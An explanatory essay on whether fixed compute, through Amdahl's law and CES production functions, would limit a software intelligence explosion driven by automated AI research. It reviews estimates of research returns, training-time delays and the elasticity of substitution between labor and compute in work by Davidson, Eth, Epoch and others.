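# The Amdahl's-law objection to a software intelligence explosion

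## The 2025 argument for accelerating software progress, and where Amdahl's law enters

A software intelligence explosion (SIE) is a hypothetical period in which AI progress keeps accelerating because AI systems improve AI software, even though the amount of computer hardware stays fixed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI able to do all AI research could plausibly cause one. Critics respond that some part of research will stay slow, especially experiments that need scarce computing power, and that this part will limit the pace of overall progress.

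The critics' reasoning has the form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture that the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. Suppose that engineers make a fraction p of a job s times faster and leave the rest alone. For the whole job,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Here 1 − p is the share of the original time taken by the part that isn't accelerated, and p/s is the share still taken by the accelerated part. If 90% of the work goes 100 times faster, the job takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of its original time, which makes it about 9 times faster. Raising s further hardly helps, because even if the 90% took no time, the other 10% would limit the speed-up to 10 times. For the same reason, a research program could go 2,000 times faster only if no more than 0.05% of its work stayed at the old speed.

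### The feedback loop

Eth and Davidson begin with a system they call ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation), which can do every task that remote research staff at an AI company do. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training is finished, the company can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that in early 2025 the chips behind one frontier training run could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and that within a few years the figure would be many millions. The number of copies grows with the size of the training run because, under the usual way of dividing training computing power between model size and data, the computing power needed to run a model grows only with the square root of that used to train it. A training run 100 times larger therefore produces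 a model that needs about 10 times as much computing power to run, on enough hardware for about 10 times as many copies.

A copy may be less productive than a human researcher. The first ASARA might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one, in which case ten million copies would match only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect that stage to be short because they estimate that the efficiency of AI software was already doubling about every six months, and they guess that the added labor might cut the doubling time to a month or two. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, still estimate that a single developer could have a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's.

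All this makes progress faster, but doesn't necessarily make it keep accelerating. Eth and Davidson illustrate the difference with a toy model in which hardware is fixed and progress consists of "papers". Each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and papers reduce the computing power needed to run a researcher but never make researchers more productive. At the start, the hardware can run one researcher. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the number of papers needed for each doubling grows.

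| Efficiency doubling | AI researchers at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months taken | SIE: papers needed | SIE: months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last, a workforce that only doubles can't keep up, and progress slows. If the number needed grows by only half each time, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. The times add up to 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, after which efficiency in the toy model is infinite. In reality, Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow the process eventually, though perhaps only after extraordinary gains. The boundary between the two outcomes is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

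Outside the toy model, they express the same balance with one number, the returns to software research, or r, which is the number of times software capacity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They count an improvement in capability as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's cognitive output as running twice as many copies would. One doubling of software requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Since the workforce has also doubled, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so doublings speed up exactly when r is above 1. In the long run, the toy fizzle corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the toy explosion to about 1.7.

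Software progress can be fast even if it fizzles. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to a year of progress at the 2025 rate from better software, better hardware and higher spending combined. If r is 3 instead, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the doubling times keep shrinking until r falls.

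### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before ASARA exists by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. The research group Epoch did this for computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. As a proxy for research effort, it counted the distinct authors who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th of 2.4. Its central estimates for fields further from current AI varied more widely: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems.

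Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r upward. Epoch's figures leave out gains from after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in steps), and including these might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures do not fully capture, could plausibly double it again. Their best guess before considering hardware is therefore about 1 to 4.

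Much of that range rests on judgement. The most relevant measurement already allows values below 1, and it covers the compute needed to train image classifiers, whereas the feedback loop depends on how much compute AI researchers need to run and how good they are. The adjustment for post-training gains relies on an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic, and the one for new capabilities relies on a qualitative argument that they matter more than efficiency. Eth and Davidson acknowledge high uncertainty, and add that r must eventually fall to zero as software nears the limit of what fixed hardware can do. They see no reason for that limit to be only slightly above the first ASARA, because human ability varies widely and AI training uses much more computation than a human upbringing.

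### Tasks left to humans

Amdahl's law can enter this argument in two ways. Humans may still have to do some tasks at human speed because AI cannot do them. Or AI may do all the thinking but still have to wait for experiments, which occupy chips for as long as they run, whether a human or an AI designed them. By definition, ASARA does every research task, which rules out the first possibility but not the second.

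The software engineer Steve Newman made the argument about leftover tasks in April 2025, in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The forecast *AI 2027* estimated that researchers without AI help or additional computing power would need well over a century to reach superintelligence. It shortened this to a few years by assuming that AI would make research 5 times faster once there is a "superhuman coder", 25 times with a superhuman AI researcher, 250 times with a superintelligent one, and 2,000 times at superintelligence. Newman objected that such speedups require nearly every detail of research to speed up. AI research includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and some of this will surely be harder to automate than the rest. In the discussion under the post, he supposed that there are 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, and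 that AI gives little help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

The forecasters answered that higher-quality work can make up for time that AI does not save. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' hours and AI does not shorten it at all, AI that chooses much better experiments could still more than double the rate of progress. This is a fair point against applying Amdahl's law mechanically, because the law describes how long a fixed job takes, and a better researcher picks a different job. Newman replied that not every bottleneck can be offset this way, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI would probably acquire late.

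Newman was persuaded more by a reply about definitions from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who was not one of the forecasters. Greenblatt pointed out that each milestone refers to the AI's weakest relevant capability, so a "superhuman AI researcher" has to outdo human researchers even at the task that would otherwise be the bottleneck. Such systems would also be fast. If they are only as good as humans at Newman's ten stubborn activities but run 30 times faster, his 100-fold ceiling rises to 3,000-fold. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew his expectation that Amdahl's law would limit research once each milestone is reached. But he did not accept the 2,000-fold figure. He now thought that milestones defined so broadly might take longer to reach, and he still doubted that such speed-ups were possible with a fairly static supply of compute,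 data and human experts.

The same trade-off applies to ASARA. We can assume that AI does every task, but that doesn't tell us when it will be able to do the last few, and there is no agreed list of the tasks. Newman later helped organize a workshop on the subject in July 2025. In the resulting report, *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found little research or data on which activities make up AI R&D, and no consensus among experts on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. The leftover tasks are therefore a reason to expect ASARA later, but they don't count against Eth and Davidson's claim, which is about what happens after ASARA.

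### Experiments on a fixed supply of compute

A thought experiment from the discussion of Newman's post helps isolate what is left of the objection. Suppose there were a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster than the originals. If pure mathematics needs no computing power, they would presumably make progress more than a thousand times faster, however varied their work is. Anyone who expects much less from a comparable workforce of AI researchers must therefore identify something that AI research needs and mathematics does not. The obvious candidate is compute for experiments.

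Whitfill and Wu describe the objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Research requires both cognitive labor and research compute. If the two are complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other, self-improvement in labor eventually stalls for lack of compute. Amdahl's law illustrates the limit. If a project spent, for illustration, a third of its time waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking would make it only three times faster.

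Eth and Davidson raise a version of this problem that affects their own evidence. Computing power grew quickly throughout the years used to estimate r, so the estimates may attribute too much software progress to the growing number of researchers and too little to the growing number of chips. If so, much of the progress might stop without new chips.

Their main answer is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithmic progress made it possible to train a system the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. A fixed stock of hardware would then support more and more experiments. But this holds only for experiments of a fixed size, as Eth and Davidson concede in a footnote. If the frontier has moved on to a "GPT-12", researchers may learn little from runs the size of GPT-3, and useful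 experiments may have to be the size of a "GPT-10". In that case researchers use the efficiency gains to keep up with the frontier. The strength of the answer therefore depends largely on whether research needs near-frontier experiments, whose size is a substantial fraction of the largest current training run.

Eth and Davidson think that AI researchers could often avoid large runs by extrapolating from small ones. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from earlier runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. That is good evidence that performance can follow smooth trends as a given kind of system grows. It is weaker evidence that small runs reveal which of two new ideas will work better at full scale, which is what the search for better algorithms depends on. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still called the evidence mixed, because extrapolation from very small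 scales works in some cases, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

Abundant labor could also get more out of each experiment. Eth and Davidson imagine AI researchers that remove bugs and design flaws before a run starts, concentrate on the most promising ideas, compare every result with all earlier ones, and stop a run as soon as the result is clear. Nobody has measured how much this would help. One participant in the discussion of Newman's post guessed that much better judgement and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of compute over 100 times more useful. The participant was extrapolating from another guess, that the median employee of an AI company is perhaps 10 times worse at using compute than the best one. Newman thought the 100-times guess was important and wanted some indicator to check it against.

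Finally, research could move toward methods that need little compute, as fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting already do. Eth and Davidson even allow that AI researchers might abandon machine learning for systems that they design explicitly, without training. They admit that this would run against decades of experience, in which general methods that exploit more computation have beaten methods that rely on human ingenuity. They attribute that pattern to computing power growing exponentially while research labor grew much more slowly. With compute fixed and labor growing very rapidly, the advantage might reverse. This argument is coherent, but it is a conjecture about a situation that has never occurred.

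They also concede that even successful workarounds may leave progress slower than it would have been with ample compute, and r substantially lower. Diminishing returns, they add, may be steeper on fixed hardware than in the historical record. In the past, each increase in computing power let researchers look for algorithms at scales nobody had explored, and they may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale. During an SIE, hardware would be fixed, so no new scales would open up.

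For these reasons Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2. The cut matters because the new range extends below the threshold of r = 1. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before if r is 2, but twice as long if r is 0.5. They chose the lower range by judgement, without modeling how compute and labor combine, and they note that a more sophisticated analysis would estimate how strongly software progress responds to each. Davidson attempted such an analysis the following month in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the CES production function, a formula economists use to calculate output from two inputs. Chan and colleagues give later central estimates of r as 1.2 to 1.9, which is within the lowered range and above 1.

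### Training time

Even if r is above 1, each new generation of AI must be trained, which takes months for the most powerful systems. If every generation needed a two-month training run and could build a successor only somewhat better than itself, those two months would correspond to 1 − p in Amdahl's formula.

Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Suppose training takes two months and algorithms then become 30 times more efficient. A developer could use the whole gain to train a more powerful model, or make the run 3 times shorter and use the remaining factor of 10 for a larger model. If each run takes k times as long as the one before, with k below 1, the total time for any number of runs stays below the length of the first run divided by 1 − k. With a first run of two months, that limit is 20 months for k = 0.9 and 8 months for k = 0.75.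 However, any gain used to shorten runs is not used to improve the AI. An SIE needs r above 1 and k below 1 at the same time, and Eth and Davidson grant that meeting one condition might rule out the other. They also mention scaffolding, prompting and short fine-tuning as ways to improve a model without retraining it.

Davidson roughly estimated the delay in a companion note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using two analyses in which retraining delays an SIE but does not prevent it. In the first, his median parameters imply that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which developers spend entirely on halving the training time, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The second, a simple spreadsheet model, gave a larger delay. Starting from a training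 run of 100 days, software reached infinity in about 16 months with retraining and 5 months without it. Starting from 30 days, retraining roughly doubled the time. The results differ because the 20% figure assumes that developers have been shortening their runs all along as progress sped up, while in the spreadsheet runs are still long when full automation arrives. The 20% figure also assumes that developers can run enough of the training in parallel for a run with half the compute to take half the time, and Davidson warns that retraining could slow progress much more if they cannot.

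Considering both compute and training time, Eth and Davidson put the probability of an SIE at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays constant once ASARA exists and that people do not deliberately slow progress. They gave the figure reluctantly, in a footnote, because they feared readers would anchor on it. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), examined the size of an SIE and gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

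## The objection as an economic model, and Davidson's replies

How much a fixed stock of chips would slow an SIE depends on how easily cognitive labor can replace research compute. In his April 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson expresses this with the CES production function, whose initials stand for "constant elasticity of substitution". If K is research compute, L is cognitive labor and Y is the pace of software progress,

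Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The weight α sets how important compute is relative to labor. Davidson weights them equally (α = 0.5) because AI companies pay a lot for more of either. The constant ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). This is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If ρ is below 0, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements.

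In that case, fixed compute caps the pace of progress. Suppose today's compute (K), labor (L) and pace (Y) all equal 1, and K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, and Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | σ | Ceiling on the pace of progress (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
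| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | none |

The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ near zero. It rises 32-fold as ρ goes from −0.2 to −0.1, although σ hardly changes. When ρ is exactly zero, the function is Cobb-Douglas. With equal weights, the pace then grows with the square root of labor, so 100 times the labor gives 10 times the pace.

The CES formula becomes Amdahl's when ρ is −1, the weight on labor is p and labor grows by a factor of s, but the two describe different situations. In Amdahl's law, no task can replace another, but workers can move between tasks. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half interpreting results, and AI takes over the coding, they can spend all their time on interpretation and work twice as fast. A fixed stock of compute cannot expand in this way. If experiments already occupy every chip, faster coding frees none of them, and if each step of progress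 needs a set amount of compute (σ = 0), extra labor adds nothing. A project that spends a third of its time waiting for experiments can become three times faster only because its chips are idle for the other two-thirds. A compute bottleneck can therefore be tighter than Amdahl's law suggests, unless better thinking gets more out of each experiment.

### An estimate borrowed from manufacturing

Davidson was answering an argument that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They accept that an SIE would be about as likely as not if researcher effort were the only input to software progress. They think it more plausible that progress also needs data from experiments, and that the two inputs are complements to some degree. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they turned to other parts of the economy,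 citing a 2014 study by the economists Oberfield and Raval that put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. With that value, they wrote, an SIE would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43, which Davidson rounds to −0.4. He could not tell where the tenfold figure came from and reconstructed the argument from the ceiling of about 6.

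The formula also supports the claim in another way, because acceleration ends well before the pace reaches its ceiling. With equal weights and K = 1, 1% more labor raises the pace by L^ρ/(1 + L^ρ) percent. This increase is 0.5% at the start and shrinks as labor grows. The returns to software research, r, fall in proportion. If r starts at 1.4, Epoch's median for computer vision, and σ is 0.7, r drops to 1 once labor has grown about fourfold. So the claim is reasonable if the manufacturing figure applies.

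The case for applying it is weak, as Epoch AI largely acknowledges. Erdil and Barnett add two pieces of indirect evidence. Of the software fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. And decades of labor-saving tools, from programming libraries to AI coding assistants, had not caused an explosion in research. The first fact suggests compute matters, but doesn't show whether labor could replace it. The second is about how research tasks complement each other, and Erdil and Barnett say it is not direct evidence about labor and experiments. They conclude that an SIE is unlikely by default but that they cannot rule out a σ of 1 or more. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* rejects an SIE mostly because of bottlenecks in experimental compute and real-world data, which the two-input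 formula leaves out.

### Whether the estimate applies to AI research

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings of about 2 to 100. He gives seven reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research, roughly from least to most important. The first three are mainly doubts about the estimates. First, ρ is hard to estimate even within manufacturing. Second, the estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while an SIE would change it by several orders of magnitude. Third, the estimates tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually find production methods that suit their inputs, as the economist Chad Jones has proposed.

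Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could make this adjustment in days or weeks. That may be too quick, since learning which new research methods work could require experiments. He also mentions an extreme case in which unlimited AI researchers work through a neural network's calculations in their heads, which would make experimental compute unnecessary. He does not consider this practical, and on fixed hardware it would use far more compute than it saved, because the AI researchers run on chips too. These three points are good reasons to distrust a ρ of −0.4, but the true value could also be lower.

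A more specific reason is that economists' estimates cover additional workers, whereas an SIE would also bring smarter and faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, which is already about the ceiling for unlimited labor at a ρ of −0.4. In the formula, however, the same ceiling applies to greater ability if it only counts as more labor. Better researchers would raise the ceiling only if they learned more from each unit of compute. They plausibly would, but the survey doesn't show how much more.

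Davidson also objects that the implied maximum speed-ups are too low. He considers a maximum below 10× implausible, which excludes any ρ below −0.3, and doubts any maximum below 30×, which leaves ρ between roughly −0.2 and 0. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and on what abundant labor could do, such as optimizing every part of the software or replacing large experiments with small ones. A washing-machine factory has no real equivalent of these small experiments. But Davidson notes that a skeptic could accept a low maximum. His argument also derives ρ from an intuition about the maximum speed, which is the quantity in dispute.

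Other people's guesses give some support to Davidson's range for ρ. In their August 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden assume that ASARA replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster, which makes 900 times as much labor. Five AI researchers estimated that this would speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, a mean of 5 implies that software improves 10 times faster. When the researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their average for software was 28 times. With 900 times the labor, the CES formula gives 10 for a ρ of −0.2 and 30 for a ρ of 0, so the two averages are close to the two ends of Davidson's range. The lowest answer, a doubling of overall progress, would correspond to a ρ of nearly −0.5, which is lower than in manufacturing.

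In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question of top speed from the opposite direction, by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | median of today's leading companies | typical of a company that expanded rapidly | the world's 100 best |
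| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company represents AI researchers who think 50 times faster than humans. Greenblatt and Lifland expect the normal company to match the slow one's total progress in at most about a tenth of the time. If so, they argue, moving from the normal company to the automated one should bring at least a similar speedup, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects much less has to explain why returns to labor should fall off just above the level of today's human researchers. One commenter replied that the slow company would do badly largely because current research methods suit the current ratio of people to chips. A company that had always had so few researchers per chip would have automated much more of its experimentation, and nobody knows how fast it would be. This weakens the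 comparison, but it also supports Davidson's view that research methods adapt to the available inputs.

Davidson's last reason is that the CES formula treats research as a chain limited by its weakest link, whereas developers may need only one route that avoids the bottleneck. If one route, such as better scaffolding or AI-generated training data, has a ρ near zero, they can use that one. But Davidson and Houlden allow that fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting may have strongly diminishing returns while the underlying model stays the same. Having several routes therefore helps only if at least one keeps working after the easy gains are gone.

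### The dispute over near-frontier experiments

Davidson's remaining reply draws on his and Eth's point that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. He argues that the real input to the CES formula is experiments, not raw compute, so doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles both labor and the number of experiments at a given level of capability. The formula then gives twice the pace for any value of ρ, and the ceiling disappears.

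The counter-argument is again that only near-frontier experiments matter. Davidson himself put it in mathematical form in the discussion of Forethought's note. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% as much compute as a frontier training run. A company with total compute C, whose frontier run takes C_f, can run E = 100 × C/C_f such experiments. Better algorithms make both the frontier run and the experiments more capable, but they don't change this ratio, so replacing K with E in the formula brings back the ceiling.

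Besides extrapolation from smaller runs, Davidson offers a historical reply. Frontier runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments must have fallen over the past decade. The objection seems to imply that algorithmic progress should have slowed as a result, but it did not.

The historical answer is weaker than it looks because, as Davidson accepted, a decade of steady progress is compatible with a fairly tight bottleneck. One commenter pointed out that a company now spending $100 million on a model instead of $1 million could still use half its training compute for 500 experiments at 0.1% of full scale. Davidson replied tentatively that companies had increased the size of frontier runs faster than their total compute. Elsewhere in the discussion he guessed that E had shrunk only a bit, or perhaps not at all, and that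 effective research labor, after allowing for duplicated work and declining average quality, had grown about tenfold. On those guesses, 1% more labor would still speed up progress by almost 0.3%, even with a ρ of −0.4.

Davidson and Greenblatt debated the remaining issue, extrapolation, in the comments on Greenblatt and Lifland's post, with Davidson defending the skeptical view. Greenblatt found it implausible that researchers would learn so little from experiments that are small relative to the frontier but large in absolute terms. Davidson asked whether researchers could have developed tool use, reasoning models or training from human feedback by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He suspected that such models are too weak to give any signal. Another commenter cited the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who said in an interview that changes that help at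 small scale can hurt at larger scale. The commenter guessed that developers usually test new training algorithms within a factor of 100 of the final run's compute.

Greenblatt replied that if progress depended so strongly on scale, most past algorithmic work would be irrelevant to future systems, yet developers still use transformers and other inventions from much smaller models. He also proposed that a company could avoid the problem by aiming for a smaller training run, of about 10^25 operations. It might give up a factor of 1,000 in training compute, which he equated with a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, but it could run far more experiments near that size. Davidson agreed that this was a plausible strategy.

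This is the best answer to the near-frontier objection, because it does not require tiny experiments to predict the behavior of huge models. But it offers only a one-time gain in the number of experiments, and it works only if a smaller system can still improve enough to make up for what the company gave up. Estimates of σ also depend on the choice of input. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu find that labor is a substitute for raw compute but a complement to near-frontier experiments.

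### Past changes in compute and labor

Greenblatt had raised a different objection to the CES argument in the discussion of Forethought's note. Since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, compute for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and the human labor devoted to frontier AI research by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck. If they were in balance in 2012 and compute has since grown 10,000 times more than labor, then with a ρ of −0.4, doubling compute today would speed up progress by less than 2%. Companies would have little reason to spend so much on compute. Greenblatt also noted that the model wrongly predicts compute's share of spending to fall as chips become cheaper.

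Davidson called the argument "pretty compelling" against the simple model and said it pushed him further toward a ρ above −0.2. He did not concede that it defeats the near-frontier version, because E has changed far less than raw compute. In that version, companies have to buy much more compute just to keep running the same number of relevant experiments, so their growing spending is expected. Another participant objected that a change in the ratio of compute to labor is weak evidence by itself, since compute has also become much cheaper relative to wages. The change in the ratio has to be compared with the change in relative prices.

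Greenblatt also described a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think 10 times slower and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. Davidson thought this was probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier model. The model implies that such a company would have no use for more compute, but Davidson expected that more compute would still help, for example by letting the company run automated searches over many designs. He did not consider the argument decisive, because a skeptic could accept the implication.

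### How soon the ceiling matters

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value makes little difference early in an SIE, when labor is 10 to 1,000 times what humans contribute. The formula gives the following paces.

| Cognitive labor (today = 1) | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = −0.1 | Pace at ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
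| 1,000 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 66 | 316 |

He is right for a tenfold increase in labor, but at 1,000 times the difference is already threefold. The effect on acceleration is larger still. With 1,000 times the labor and a ρ of −0.2, another 1% of labor raises the pace by only 0.2%, compared with 0.5% under Cobb-Douglas. This reduces r to 40% of its initial value, so r would have to start above 2.5 to stay above 1. That is higher than Eth and Davidson's final range of 0.5 to 2, but within the range of 1 to 4 that they gave before allowing for compute. The earlier range is the fairer comparison because the CES formula already includes the compute bottleneck.

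Because Davidson and Houlden's ASARA starts with 900 times today's labor, a ρ of −0.2 could prevent acceleration almost as soon as full automation arrives, even though software would be improving about 10 times faster than today. This calculation assumes that experiments will not come to need less compute. If they do, the bottleneck takes effect later or not at all.

### Davidson's forecasts

Davidson tentatively put the chance of an SIE despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. He defined an SIE here as effective training compute growing by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware. Effective training compute is computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so on fixed hardware the algorithms would have to become at least 100,000 times more efficient. The estimate is not directly comparable with Eth and Davidson's 30% to 60%, which did not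 require that much progress within a year. Davidson was unsure whether he disagreed with Epoch AI about the outcome.

Davidson and Houlden forecast about a 60% chance of more than three years of overall AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in the same time. They assume that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson's earlier threshold of five orders of magnitude corresponds to five years of progress.

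Their model keeps the compute for AI research constant after ASARA arrives and sets σ to 1, so fixed compute slows progress but does not cap it. They account for the lack of new chips partly by lowering r, from 4 to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, and then to 1.7 because the scale of hardware is fixed. They lower it again because returns worsen as software improves, which leaves a median of 1.2. They also assume that ASARA immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

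That initial jump accounts for much of the 60%. Because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times faster than in recent years. The median jump of 8 is enough without further acceleration, provided that progress doesn't soon slow down. A ceiling would change the forecast. At a ρ of −0.4, even unlimited labor could not quite make software progress six times faster. At −0.2, a sixfold pace requires 100 times today's labor, and the 20-fold pace needed for ten years of progress in one requires 100,000 times.

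## Attempts to measure whether labor can replace compute

Davidson's range for ρ rests largely on a judgement about how fast research could possibly go. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu instead tried to estimate σ from what AI companies actually bought. They describe progress in algorithms as

dA/dt = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ.

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the CES function of research compute K and cognitive labor L, and θ is a scale constant. If the exponent φ is above 1, proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms improve, and if it is below 1, they get harder. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel.

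Once AI can fully replace human researchers, L is the humans plus all the AI copies the company's chips can run, and the number of copies grows in proportion to A. If hardware is fixed, the outcome depends on how much of that growth passes through F. The conditions for explosive growth are as follows, where α is the weight on compute and r = λ/(1 − φ).

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | In terms of r, if φ is below 1 |
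|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | r > 1 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 | (1 − α)r > 1 |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | no value of r is enough |

When σ is above 1, labor alone can raise F without limit, so the usual condition for an explosion applies. At σ = 1, only labor's share of the growth counts. Below 1, fixed compute caps F, and algorithmic progress can explode only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

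### Inferring σ from prices

A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The size of the response reveals σ:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant,

where H is the number of staff, w the wage and p the price of compute. Suppose labor becomes ten times more expensive relative to compute. If σ is 1, the company uses ten times as much compute per person and its spending shares stay the same. If σ is 2, it uses a hundred times as much, and if σ is 0.5, only about three times as much.

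Whitfill and Wu estimated this equation on 27 firm-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their headcounts include all staff, not only researchers. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Compute prices are rental rates for the chips that each company probably used. They had almost no data on research compute, so they divided Epoch's estimates of training compute by three, the ratio that the news outlet The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

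With raw compute as the input, the estimated σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34). If that estimate is right, labor can easily replace compute, and an SIE requires only that r be greater than 1.

The second version, like Davidson's, replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments, E = xK/T. Here T is training compute, and x is 1,000 if runs a thousandth of the size are just as informative. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the standard error is large enough that the estimate is indistinguishable from zero, where extra labor adds nothing.

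### Why the same data give opposite answers

Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. They must therefore have increased their use of compute by more than its relative price fell, as buyers do when they treat compute as a substitute for labor.

The cost of a near-frontier experiment is the price of compute multiplied by the size of the run. Frontier runs grew faster than compute prices fell, so these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. If companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on them, staff apparently could not replace the experiments.

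Much of the second result, however, depends on the assumption about research compute. If K is always T/3, then E is the same for every company in every year, so the data contain no variation in the input the regression is about. Substituting T/3 for K removes research compute from the regression, which then estimates only how headcount moved with relative prices and the size of training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

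The ratio was probably also far from a third. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. An error of the same size every year would not affect the estimate of σ, because the constant would absorb it, but a ratio that changed over time would. The companies have not published the figures needed to check whether it did.

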